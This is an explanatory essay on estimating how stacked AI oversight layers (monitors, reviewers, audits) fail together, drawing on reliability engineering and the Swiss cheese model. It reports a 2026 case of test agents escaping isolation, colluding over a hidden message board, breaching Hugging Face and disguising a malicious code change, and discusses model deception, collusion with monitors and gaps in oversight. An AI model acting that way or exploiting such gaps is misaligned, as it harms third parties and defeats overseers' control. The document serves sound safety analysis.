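# How stacked layers of AI oversight fail together, and how to estimate the risk

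## What stacked oversight is and how its reliability is usually estimated

Stacked oversight places several checks, called layers, in sequence between an AI system's work and the harm that a fault in that work could cause. A layer may be a program that scans the system's output, a second AI model that reviews it, a person who has to approve it, or an auditor who re-examines it weeks later. Every layer misses some faults. Developers expect later layers to catch most of what earlier ones miss, so that the stack misses far fewer faults than any single layer would. How many fewer depends on whether the layers tend to miss the same faults, which the usual estimate does not account for.

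The idea is much older than AI, and engineers call it defence in depth. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) traces it to military strategy. A country that wants to protect its capital spreads its budget over early warning, an army, an air force, diplomacy and allies rather than spending it all on one. Nuclear engineers applied the idea to reactors, and *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) lists a condenser to cool the reactor, automatic systems that respond to pressure and temperature thresholds, and confined spaces. One argument for layers is that further spending on a single defence usually adds less and less protection. Another is that people are bad at proving that any single defence is sound. A layer that fails to stop a threat may also delay it or raise an alarm.

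One reader of OscarD's post objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a very good one can fail, and that they don't see a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one. OscarD answered that the choice still arises because resources are scarce. It arises constantly in AI oversight, because a skilled reviewer can't spend the same hour on two layers.

AI developers have adopted the language of defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, report that OpenAI listed it as a core principle in its statement "How we think about safety and alignment", which was online in July 2025. They also report that Google DeepMind appealed to the idea in connection with misuse in a 2025 paper on technical AI safety. The motive is clear, since the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which they quote, found no method that could reliably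 prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Dung and Mai do not mention either company claiming that its layers fail independently. Developers can rely on layers without assuming independence, but multiplying the layers' miss rates together requires that assumption.

### Three checks on one code change

Take an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and suppose that it writes a change to a company's code. An automated monitor reads the change and either blocks it or passes it on. A human reviewer reads what the monitor passed and approves or rejects it. Some weeks later an audit goes back over changes already in use. Each layer has a miss rate of 10%: of the faults that are really there, it fails to stop or report one in ten. (These figures are invented, as are all the others in the worked examples below, unless a source's name goes with them.)

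The usual estimate is the product of the three rates:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

By this estimate, the joint miss rate, the share of faults that every layer misses, is one in a thousand. If the agent puts 2,000 faults a year into the code, two of them get past every layer. A fault counts as caught even when only the audit finds it, by which time the faulty code may have been running for weeks. Faults can therefore still cause problems before they are caught, even when the joint miss rate is low.

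The product rule holds only under independence, the condition in which knowing that one layer missed a fault tells you nothing about whether another did. Dung and Mai show how much weight the assumption carries. They compare a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, and harm requires all of them to fail, the probability of harm is 0.0000000001. If they fail in exactly the same circumstances, it stays at 0.1, which is ten times worse than the single better technique. (The techniques that they go on to examine are ways of training and designing AI systems, not monitors and reviewers, but the arithmetic is the same.)

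### The chain rule and the limits

A correct calculation follows one fault through the stack. Write A for the event that the monitor misses it, B for the event that the reviewer misses it, and C for the event that the audit misses it. Then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds whatever the layers have in common. The second term is the reviewer's miss rate on faults the monitor missed. The third is the audit's miss rate on faults both the monitor and the reviewer missed. Independence is the special case in which both of these rates equal the ordinary 10%.

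Suppose a monitor, a reviewer and an audit each miss 10% of 1,000 faults. If their misses were independent, about one fault would be expected to get past all three. Now suppose the 100 faults the monitor misses are subtle ones, and the reviewer misses 40 of them and the audit misses 24 of those 40. The reviewer's overall miss rate is still 10% if the reviewer misses only 60 of the 900 faults the monitor caught, and the audit's overall rate can be 10% in the same way. The stack then lets through 24 faults instead of one, even though each layer still misses 10% overall.

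| How the misses overlap | P(B given A) | P(C given A and B) | Faults missed by all three, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault is missed by all three, because the monitor and the reviewer never miss the same one | 0 | does not arise | 0 |
| Independent layers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Partial overlap, as in the example above | 0.4 | 0.6 | 24 |
| All three layers miss the same 100 faults | 1 | 1 | 100 |

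The top and bottom rows show the limits on the joint miss rate when we know nothing about how the layers' misses depend on each other. Any fault that all three layers miss is also missed by the best layer, so the joint miss rate can't exceed the smallest single miss rate, here 0.1. It can be as low as zero, because each layer could miss a different 100 of the 1,000 faults. (With very poor layers the lower limit rises. Three layers that each catch 20% of faults catch at most 60% between them, so at least 40% get through.) With three miss rates of 10%, the joint miss rate can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, which for 2,000 faults a year means that all three layers miss between 0 and 200. The product of the three rates, 0.001, is close to the bottom of that range.

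Measuring how often layers miss the same faults narrows the range of possible miss rates for the whole stack. If a test shows that 4% of faults get past both the monitor and the reviewer, the stack cannot miss more than 4%, however bad the audit is. But testing every pair of layers does not determine the stack's miss rate. Suppose that 1% of faults get past both layers in each pair, as independence would predict. The same ten faults in every thousand could get past all three layers. The stack's miss rate would then be 1%, ten times the product of the three layers' individual miss rates.

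Whether the two miss rates can simply be multiplied also depends on how the 10% was measured. In daily operation, the reviewer sees only what the monitor has passed, so a miss rate calculated from this record is already P(B given A). Multiplying it by the monitor's miss rate is correct even if the two layers are heavily dependent. A miss rate from a separate trial, in which the reviewer gets faults that no monitor has filtered, is P(B), and multiplying that by the monitor's miss rate assumes independence. Both figures are called "the reviewer's miss rate", so they are easy to confuse, and using the second can make the product badly wrong.

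### Reason's Swiss cheese

Most people's picture of layers comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Larouzee and Le Coze trace it to an evening in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who ran an air-safety investigation bureau in Canberra, suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s.

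*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) set out the theory behind the drawing. An accident in a well-defended system needs several causes at once, each necessary and none sufficient, which together open a "trajectory of opportunity" through the defences. These causes include active failures, which are errors and violations by people at the controls, and latent failures, which are decisions by designers, managers or regulators whose harmful effects stay hidden until a local event triggers them. As evidence, Reason used an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, which identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. People were responsible for at least 92% of these causes, but plant operators had initiated only about 8%. Most came from maintenance or from decisions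 higher up in the organisation.

Ten years later, *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for medical readers, gave the model its familiar form, in which each defence is a slice of cheese and its weaknesses are the holes. The holes keep opening, shutting and moving, and harm usually occurs only when holes in many slices briefly line up. Active failures tend to open short-lived holes. Latent conditions (previously called latent failures) create circumstances that provoke mistakes, such as time pressure, understaffing, fatigue and inexperience. They also leave long-lasting holes in the defences, such as untrustworthy alarms and unworkable procedures.

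Reason's article gives little support for the idea that each slice's holes move independently, though the drawing alone may suggest it. He wrote that mishaps are far from random and fall into recurrent patterns, and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors regardless of who is working. A company that replaces one overloaded reviewer with another who is equally overloaded should expect much the same misses. A single decision about staffing or deadlines can also open holes in several slices at once.

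The running example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 90% of the agent's faults arise in ordinary weeks, when each layer misses 5% of them. The other 10% arise in deadline weeks. The changes are then so large that the monitor reads only part of each, the reviewer hurries and the auditors sample thinly, and every layer misses 55%. Each layer's average miss rate is still 10%, since 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.1. Suppose further that within either kind of week the layers are perfectly independent. The joint miss rate is then

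0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.017

which is about 17 times the product of the averages. The chain rule explains where the increase comes from. A fault that has passed the monitor has a 55% chance of dating from a deadline week, so the reviewer misses nearly a third of such faults, and the audit misses about half of those that get past both. Almost every joint miss happens in a deadline week. A team that tested its layers only in ordinary weeks would report 5% for each and arrive at a product of about one in 8,000.

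### The quarrel over the picture

Critics of the model argue that its picture of separate slices makes it easy to treat coupled layers as separate. This concern dates back to the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which was published before Reason drew the slices. Perrow was concerned with systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly reaches another. Reason cited Perrow in 1990 and agreed that such systems contain more latent failures, but his drawing doesn't show the coupling.

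Nancy Leveson, an engineer who developed a rival method of accident analysis, wrote in 2011 that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers and some randomness in whether the holes line up. In the same passage, which Larouzee and Le Coze quote, Leveson called the model another version of the 1930s domino model, in which one event topples the next. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argued that people who presuppose independent subsystems may work on the quality of each component and never look at the system as a whole. *Pure reason*, an article in the magazine Safeguard on Reason's work, describes Swiss cheese as a static metaphor that does not capture the gradual erosion of defences. A 10% miss rate measured last year may therefore be out of date.

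Some evidence suggests that people do read the picture this way. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) told medical readers that the holes open and close at random and that harm follows when they all align by chance. Perneger then tested health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, most knew that a slice was a barrier and a hole a failure, but only about half correctly read the arrow as a path towards an accident. They also report that most thought fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding a barrier. These results show that professionals disagree about what the drawing means, but the test did not cover independence, so it does not show how many of them would multiply the layers' failure probabilities.

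*Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), warns against assuming that safeguards fail independently and gives surgery on the wrong side of a patient as an example. Three checks should prevent it: side markings on X-rays, a protocol for signing the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a review of the record and the mark in the operating room. In an emergency, all three can fail together. A hurried technologist mislabels or reverses the film, a hurried surgeon does not notice, the patient is unconscious, and the site is never signed or is signed too hastily to protect anyone. AHRQ adds that safeguards in health care fail together distressingly often, more often than they would if they were independent, because poor work schedules and inconsistent equipment make many of them likely to fail at the same time.

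Defenders of the model answer that its critics have ignored the theory behind the drawing. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that the objections concern only the simplified picture of 2000. In earlier versions, Reason had drawn a separate path from managerial decisions straight to the defences, after studying accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Larouzee and Le Coze also accept Reason's view that no experiment could refute the model and that it was never meant to be scientific in that sense. It is useful because it gives people with different training a picture they can discuss.

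Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, contrasts Reason's model with a row of dominoes, where the fall of the first is sufficient to bring down the last. In Reason's model, each barrier failure is necessary for the accident but none is sufficient, and if one barrier fails, the next is expected to hold. Hopkins then states the product rule in words, writing that if the barriers are independent and each has a small chance of failing, the chance that all fail together is exceedingly small. He adds in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but that this "is not the fault of the model". On this view, major accidents happen because barriers that people believed to be in place were not, rather than through freak coincidence.

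For estimating risk, the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Both hold that real barriers depend on one another, and they differ over whether the Swiss cheese diagram is to blame when people forget this. Hopkins is right that the domino comparison misdescribes the theory. Leveson's remark about independence still holds, at least as a warning about how the diagram is used, since even a careful defender starts by multiplying the layers' failure probabilities and mentions dependence in a footnote. The diagram can be drawn to show dependence. Dung and Mai draw one stack whose slices all have the same holes, one in which a single hole runs straight through, and one in which the holes are scattered enough to block every path. But the diagram can't provide a value for P(B given A), the probability that layer B fails given that layer A has failed.

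### Three routes to a joint miss

The first route is a shared cause, where one condition or shared part makes several layers miss the same fault without any of them influencing the others. OscarD's example is a security system whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run on one power supply. In the code example, the monitor and the audit might both use the same AI model, which fails to recognise a certain kind of bug. The deadline weeks and the emergency in the operating room are also shared causes. Common-cause analysis is the method for finding such causes. One simple measure of their effect is the beta factor, the share of a layer's misses that come from a cause affecting all the layers at once.

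A layer can also weaken the one after it. A reviewer who sees that the monitor has passed a change may feel reassured and read it less closely. This dependence arises because the reviewer acts second and knows the monitor's verdict, so hiding the verdict would remove it. Hiding the verdict would not help with a bug that neither of them can recognise. In 1990 Reason described a version of this problem, in which elaborate defences in depth make a system opaque to the people who control it and leave them little to do but monitor. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a similar worry about guards at nuclear plants, who may shirk if they count on others to do the work. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that such arguments show the need to think carefully about the size of a guard force, but do not show that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit. Bunn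 also cited evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that some of these problems had appeared at American plants after the regulator ordered more security in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The chain rule shows when Bunn's reply holds for a code review and when it fails. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of faults, but relaxes when a monitor checks the code first and misses 30% of the faults the monitor lets through. If the monitor misses 10%, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 of all faults. That is three times the 0.01 obtained by multiplying their standalone miss rates, but still much better than the reviewer alone. If the monitor misses 50%, the pair misses 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the company would have been safer without the monitor. A monitor this weak does net harm once the reviewer misses more than 20% of the faults it lets through.

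The remaining way for the estimate to go wrong is that degradation mechanisms, the processes that raise a layer's miss rate, can make one another worse. The three that matter most for human checks are a narrow question put to the reviewer, attention spread over too many items, and too little time. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, Reason describes an overworked and undermanned crew whose lapse was compounded by strong management pressure to keep to a tight schedule. In the code example, suppose that a narrow question alone raises the reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 20%, and that halving the time alone does the same. Adding the two increases to the original rate gives 30%. But a reviewer with a narrow question can still notice a fault outside it while reading around, and that takes time. With half the time as well, the miss rate might be 50%.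 If the monitor and the audit are unchanged and all three layers are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005, five times the original estimate. The increase arises because the reviewer's 10% was wrong for the actual working conditions, not because the layers depend on one another. If the same lack of time also weakens the audit, the two layers have a shared cause of failure as well.

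## Listing the layers and what they share

An estimate of joint failure starts with an inventory of the whole stack, because nobody will notice a shared weakness if each team describes only its own check. For example, the same deadline can rush the reviewer and make the audit less thorough. For each layer, the estimator records what information the layer receives, who or what runs it, what it relies on, and what would count as a miss. The entries should describe how people work in an ordinary week, which may differ from the written procedure.

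For the agent that changes a company's code, the inventory might look like this (the details are invented, like the 10% miss rates):

| Layer | What reaches it | Who or what runs it | What it relies on | What counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The changed code and a log of the agent's actions | An AI model from the same family as the agent, with instructions from the platform team | The model, the log, the instructions | It passes a faulty change |
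| Reviewer | The changed code, a summary written by the agent, the monitor's verdict | An engineer on the product team | The summary, enough time before release | The engineer approves a faulty change |
| Audit | Changes already in use, with their logs and summaries | Two members of the platform team, helped by a model from the same family that picks out what they should read | The model, the logs, the summaries, a fixed number of hours | The auditors do not report a faulty change, whether or not they opened it |

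The last column is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the auditors open one change in five and find 90% of the faults in those. They miss the other 10%, plus every fault in the changes they don't open, so the estimate should use a miss rate of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, though the auditors might well report 10%. The person who answers alerts needs a separate row, because an on-call engineer can dismiss a flag that the monitor raised correctly, and that miss should count against the engineer rather than the monitor.

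An inventory of layers is valid for only one kind of work. If a company runs its monitor on code for customers but not on internal experiments, the monitor's miss rate for those experiments is 100%.

### How nuclear analysts code shared failures

The nuclear industry has recorded shared failures for decades. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, published in 2007, is a manual for analysts who read failure reports from American plants and decide which failures belong together. The database goes back to 1980. An event counts as a common-cause failure if it meets four criteria:

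1. Two or more components fail, work badly, or have a defect that would have made them fail if the plant had needed them.
2. The failures come close enough together to put the plant's safety function in doubt.
3. A single cause and a single coupling mechanism link them.
4. They do not result from the failure of outside equipment, such as a power supply.

The wording about defects matters because safety equipment is idle most of the time. If a circuit breaker is in the wrong position, analysts count the pump behind it as failed, even if someone finds the mistake before anyone needs the pump. For idle equipment, they look for related failures within 1.25 times the interval between tests. An AI monitor that nobody has tested for three months could likewise have been missing some kind of fault for most of that time.

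The manual distinguishes the cause of a failure from its coupling factor. The cause is the reason a component failed, and the coupling factor is whatever exposed several components to the same cause. At one plant, a cooling pump's bearing overheated because the pump and its motor were misaligned. Eleven days later, another pump failed the same way. The cause was misalignment, and the manual gives the case as an example of coupling through maintenance staff, where one team looks after several machines.

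Causes come in chains. A pump may fail because of humidity, but the humidity came from a steam leak and reached the pump because someone had not sealed a cabinet properly. Plant reports often stop at the humidity, so the database usually records this "proximate" cause and not the root cause. Most reports on AI oversight will also stop at the proximate cause. For example, a report may record that the reviewer was in a hurry but not who set the schedule.

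Distinguishing root causes from coupling factors helps in choosing a remedy. Addressing the root cause makes every component more reliable, but the manual warns that it does not necessarily reduce the fraction of failures that are shared. If a company trains its platform team better, both the monitor's instructions and the audit should improve, but both will still miss whatever the team doesn't know about. Giving the audit to another team removes the coupling, although each layer may still miss as many faults as before. The manual recommends doing both where possible, and adds that coupling factors are usually easier to see than root causes, and so easier to interrupt.

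Its five classes of coupling factor carry over to AI oversight reasonably well:

- **Quality** covers a common origin. Two diesel generators failed because one manufacturing process had left their pins brittle. Two AI checkers trained from the same base model have a common origin too.
- **Design** covers the layout of the system and the parts inside each component. In one case, air trapped in a supply pipe cut off two pumps that drew water from the top of the pipe, while a pump that drew from the side kept running. A reviewer who reads the code as well as the summary has a similar advantage.
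- **Maintenance** covers common schedules, procedures and staff for upkeep and testing.
- **Operation** covers the people and instructions that run the equipment from day to day. Two pumps delivered the wrong flow because an error in the procedure had led operators to set both speed controls wrongly. A checklist that omits a type of fault could mislead two reviewers in the same way.
- **Environment** covers outside stresses, such as fire and flood, and also whatever flows through the components. Three of four pumps at one plant wore out because the seawater they drew was full of abrasive particles.

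Excluding outside equipment prevents double counting. Engineers can put a power supply into a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, and give it its own probability. They do the same when one component's failure causes another to fail. Some links between failures are too obscure or too expensive to model individually, so engineers cover them with a numerical allowance, of which the beta factor is a simple form. A power failure that is already in the fault tree is therefore left out of the allowance.

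An estimator should therefore treat two kinds of log failure differently. If the logging service stops, the monitor and the audit both lose their input, and that event should have its own line in the calculation. If the log keeps running but omits certain actions, both layers appear to work normally while using bad data, as with the gritty seawater. This second kind of failure belongs with the coupling factors.

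### What the three layers have in common

With the inventory done, the estimator can go through it looking for repeated entries. In the code example there are five.

| Coupling factor | Monitor | Reviewer | Audit | Nearest nuclear class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family | Judges the change | Wrote the summary the engineer reads | Picks out what the auditors read | Quality |
| Same logs | Uses them | Does not use them | Uses them | Outside equipment if the log stops, environment if it misleads |
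| Same summary | Does not use it | Uses it | Uses it | Environment |
| Same team | Platform team writes the instructions | Product team | Platform team does the audit | Maintenance or operation |
| Same deadline | Reads only part of very large changes | Hurries | Has the same hours for more changes | Environment |

The classes in the last column are a matter of judgement, and they matter much less than the number of layers each item affects. The deadline affects all three layers. The logs, the summary and the team each affect two, so if one of them causes both layers to miss a fault, the third can still catch it.

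The model family affects all three layers, including the human reviewer, because the agent belongs to that family and writes the summary the reviewer reads. If models of this family don't recognise a certain kind of bug, the summary will not mention it. Suppose 3% of faults are of this kind, and the monitor and the audit miss all of them. If the engineer still misses only 10%, these faults alone produce a joint miss rate of 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003, three times what the product rule gives for all faults together. If the engineer trusts the summary and misses half of them, the rate is 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015. An estimator who filled in the reviewer's cell with "human, so not affected" would underestimate this rate by a factor of five.

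The reviewer also sees the monitor's verdict, but the table has no row for it because this is one layer influencing the next. The chain rule accounts for that influence directly by using the reviewer's miss rate on changes the monitor has passed.

People can easily leave out a row, particularly if they run one of the layers and think of it as separate. Under the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure, a second analyst reviews every coded event and settles any differences with the first, and then an outside contractor checks the work. A company could at least have two people fill in the table separately, including one who runs none of the layers.

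### A grid for alignment techniques

Dung and Mai made a table of this kind for seven real techniques for training or designing safe AI systems, showing which of seven conditions might defeat each one. They wanted to know whether the techniques' failures are closer to independent or to perfectly correlated. In their ten-technique example, the chance of all ten failing together is one in ten billion if failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. They released the analysis in 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI.

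Three of the techniques build on the way developers already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers those people prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings that another model gives based on written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that that model will outperform its supervisor.

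The other four are more varied. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI then learns from the combined result.

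One condition is that a technique may be so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that developers won't use it. AI capabilities may also grow extremely large or jump suddenly. A model may learn early in training to pretend that it has the goals its developers want, or several models may collude. Another condition is emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many other areas. Judging a piece of work may be about as hard as doing it. A model may also behave well in training but carry the wrong lesson into new situations.

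In the published grid, "yes" means that the condition threatens the technique:

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Wrong lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
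| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Of the 49 cells, 27 are "yes". RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion, because no AI takes part in its feedback. All three techniques are cheap, but a developer who stacked them would have close to one layer of protection against most of these conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because only one condition in the grid, wrong lessons from training, threatens both. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system, and it is unclear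 whether developers could afford it.

Some of the marks are unreliable. The grid marks iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but the accompanying text says that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. The text also describes capability growth as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the grid marks it "unclear". These disagreements were in the 2025 preprint and remain in the published version. If the text is right in all three places, 30 cells should be "yes". The discussion also treats representation engineering as safe from wrong lessons, though both the grid and the detailed analysis list wrong lessons as one of its failure modes.

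The larger limitation is that the grid rests on judgement. Dung and Mai describe it as exploratory, and they did not measure any failures. A "yes" means that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under some condition. It doesn't show how likely the condition is, or whether two techniques with a "yes" in the same column would fail on the same occasion. So the grid makes it hard to believe that the three cheap techniques fail independently, but we can't use it to estimate their joint failure rate. If each fails 10% of the time, as in the example, that rate could be anywhere between one in a thousand and 10%.

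It also doesn't cover oversight layers. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and similar checks, which they think are promising additions to a stack because they work so differently. Two of the columns probably still matter for monitors and AI reviewers. A monitor could collude with the agent it watches, and if judging code is no easier than writing it, every checker is weaker.

### Several layers, one signal

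Layers that are listed separately may get their information from the same place. *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, covers three kinds of oversight: audits before a model's release, monitoring while the model is working, and investigations after something goes wrong. Different people may carry these out, months apart. The report examines five sources of information for them: the model's behaviour, its chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before acting), its internal activations and circuits, the design of its memory, and training for honesty.

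Taylor and colleagues draw on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis to conclude that the properties current oversight depends on are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. They advise developers to track and report changes in these properties, and to develop newer techniques as fallbacks.

If models come to reason in ways that their written chain of thought does not show, the monitors, auditors and investigators that rely on it would all become less effective at the same time, even though no layer has broken down and nobody has changed a procedure. This is a concern for a joint estimate, so the inventory should name each layer's signal precisely. "Reads the agent's chain of thought" should appear in every row where it is true, because "reviews the agent's activity" is too vague to show which signal the layer uses.

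Expert predictions are weaker evidence than a record of layers failing together. Such records are rare in AI, but one event in 2026 produced an unusually detailed one.

### Coding the OpenAI incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI, joined by a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

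Many of OpenAI's usual layers were not running during these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the tests. The tests also lacked two layers used in its customer products: safety classifiers and an "auto-review" model that checks risky actions. The only remaining layers were security tools that watched for unusual network and account activity, and the staff who responded to them.

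The dates come from OpenAI's blog post and its longer technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents using such a board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
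| 5 July | After an outage, an alert led responders to signs that a shared software server was under someone else's control | They took the server offline and tightened access, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach, which had taken place from 11 to 13 July | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and on 20 July it connected them with the breach |

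OpenAI made the connection nine days after the breach began, 23 days after on-call staff let the test continue, and about eight weeks after the first sighting. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI, so the victim noticed the break-in before the company running the agents did. Axios drew attention to the June alert in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That alert is the most informative entry for estimating the risk, because a tool worked and responders correctly found the source, but the stack still failed at the next step.

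OpenAI had automated monitors but had not extended them to this work, so it is unclear whether they count as failed layers. A nuclear analyst would count a pump with its breaker in the wrong position as failed, but would leave out a pump that nobody installed. Similarly, if OpenAI's staff were counting on the monitors during tests, several layers failed together. If not, the tests had fewer layers than the stack that protects customers. Either way, each missing layer has a miss rate of 100% for these tests, and a risk estimate based on the customer stack would be far too low.

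The coupling factor fairly clearly belongs to the operation class, because all these layers were missing from the same kind of work. It is less clear that their absence had a single cause, which the scheme requires, because the reasons for it differed. OpenAI left off the classifiers on purpose, to measure what the models could do at full strength, while its chain-of-thought monitoring had historically concentrated on coding rather than research work.

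The human layers fit the criteria better. The team in May, the on-call staff in June and the responders in July each had part of the evidence. The June responders knew about the message board, yet eight days later it was not apparent to the leaders handling the next alert. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. That suggests the cause was an inadequate procedure, and that the coupling was again through operation, since the same procedure governed all three groups. But we are inferring this from the remedy. OpenAI's account of 27 June gives the decision without the reasoning, and the company says it is still reviewing how staff handled the early signs. We don't know whether those on call were short of time, had too many alerts, or saw their job as judging a security problem and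 not the behaviour of a model. The right code for the cause of the June decision is therefore "unknown", which the nuclear scheme uses for causes that analysts can't identify.

A deadline may also have linked the layers. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces part of a New York Times report on two employees who had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring new models during testing. According to the employees, the executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time, and they added no new security measures. If so, one decision about timing left several layers missing at once. The newspaper based its account on messages it saw and on what the employees told it. The account is compatible with the outside view of Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control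 incidents* that known methods of control would have prevented the incident and that OpenAI had not put adequate protections in place.

OpenAI similarly says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect this behaviour with the benefit of hindsight, so the incident is no longer a fair test of its miss rate. An alert also stops nothing unless someone acts on it, and in June someone decided not to act on one. If every detector reports to the same on-call staff, those staff are a common dependency, however different the detectors are. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is working on ways to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

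OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR's independent investigation did not set out to confirm OpenAI's account, and it did not cover how well the safeguards worked or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active at the time. Without that information, an analyst who can list the layers that failed still can't work out how often they would fail together.

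METR's investigation was also a late layer of oversight, with coupling factors of its own. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts supplied by OpenAI, too much for three people to read in six days on site. They therefore relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They checked how complete the records were by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and spot-checked the analysis where they could. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's write-up did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had another instance of the model review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound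 too concerning. They saw no sign that either instance was lying, but said they could not rule out that the model had misled them elsewhere.

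## How narrowed scope, thin attention and short review time weaken human checks

OpenAI's on-call staff may have let the June test continue because they saw their job narrowly, had too many alerts or were short of time. These possibilities correspond to the three degradation mechanisms. Scope framing is how someone defines the question for a reviewer, which determines what the reviewer never looks at. Attention allocation is how the reviewer divides limited effort among the items within scope, and reduced review time leaves less effort to divide.

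Dividing the problem into scope, attention and time is a working choice, not a standard taxonomy, and researchers divide it in other ways. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the influences on oversight into human, technical and organisational factors, and counts available time as organisational. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the several roles a user has to play at once, the volume of material, the mental effort, cognitive biases and poor interfaces. Separating scope, attention and time is convenient for estimating miss rates because they call for different remedies. Extra time may help a reviewer who skimmed a file, but it won't help one who had no reason to open it.

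### Faults outside the reviewer's question

Suppose, with invented figures, that a checklist covers 80% of the faults a coding agent makes, and a reviewer misses 10% of the faults on the checklist. If the reviewer never looks beyond the checklist, the true miss rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, or 28%. A company that tests the reviewer only with faults from the checklist will still measure 10%.

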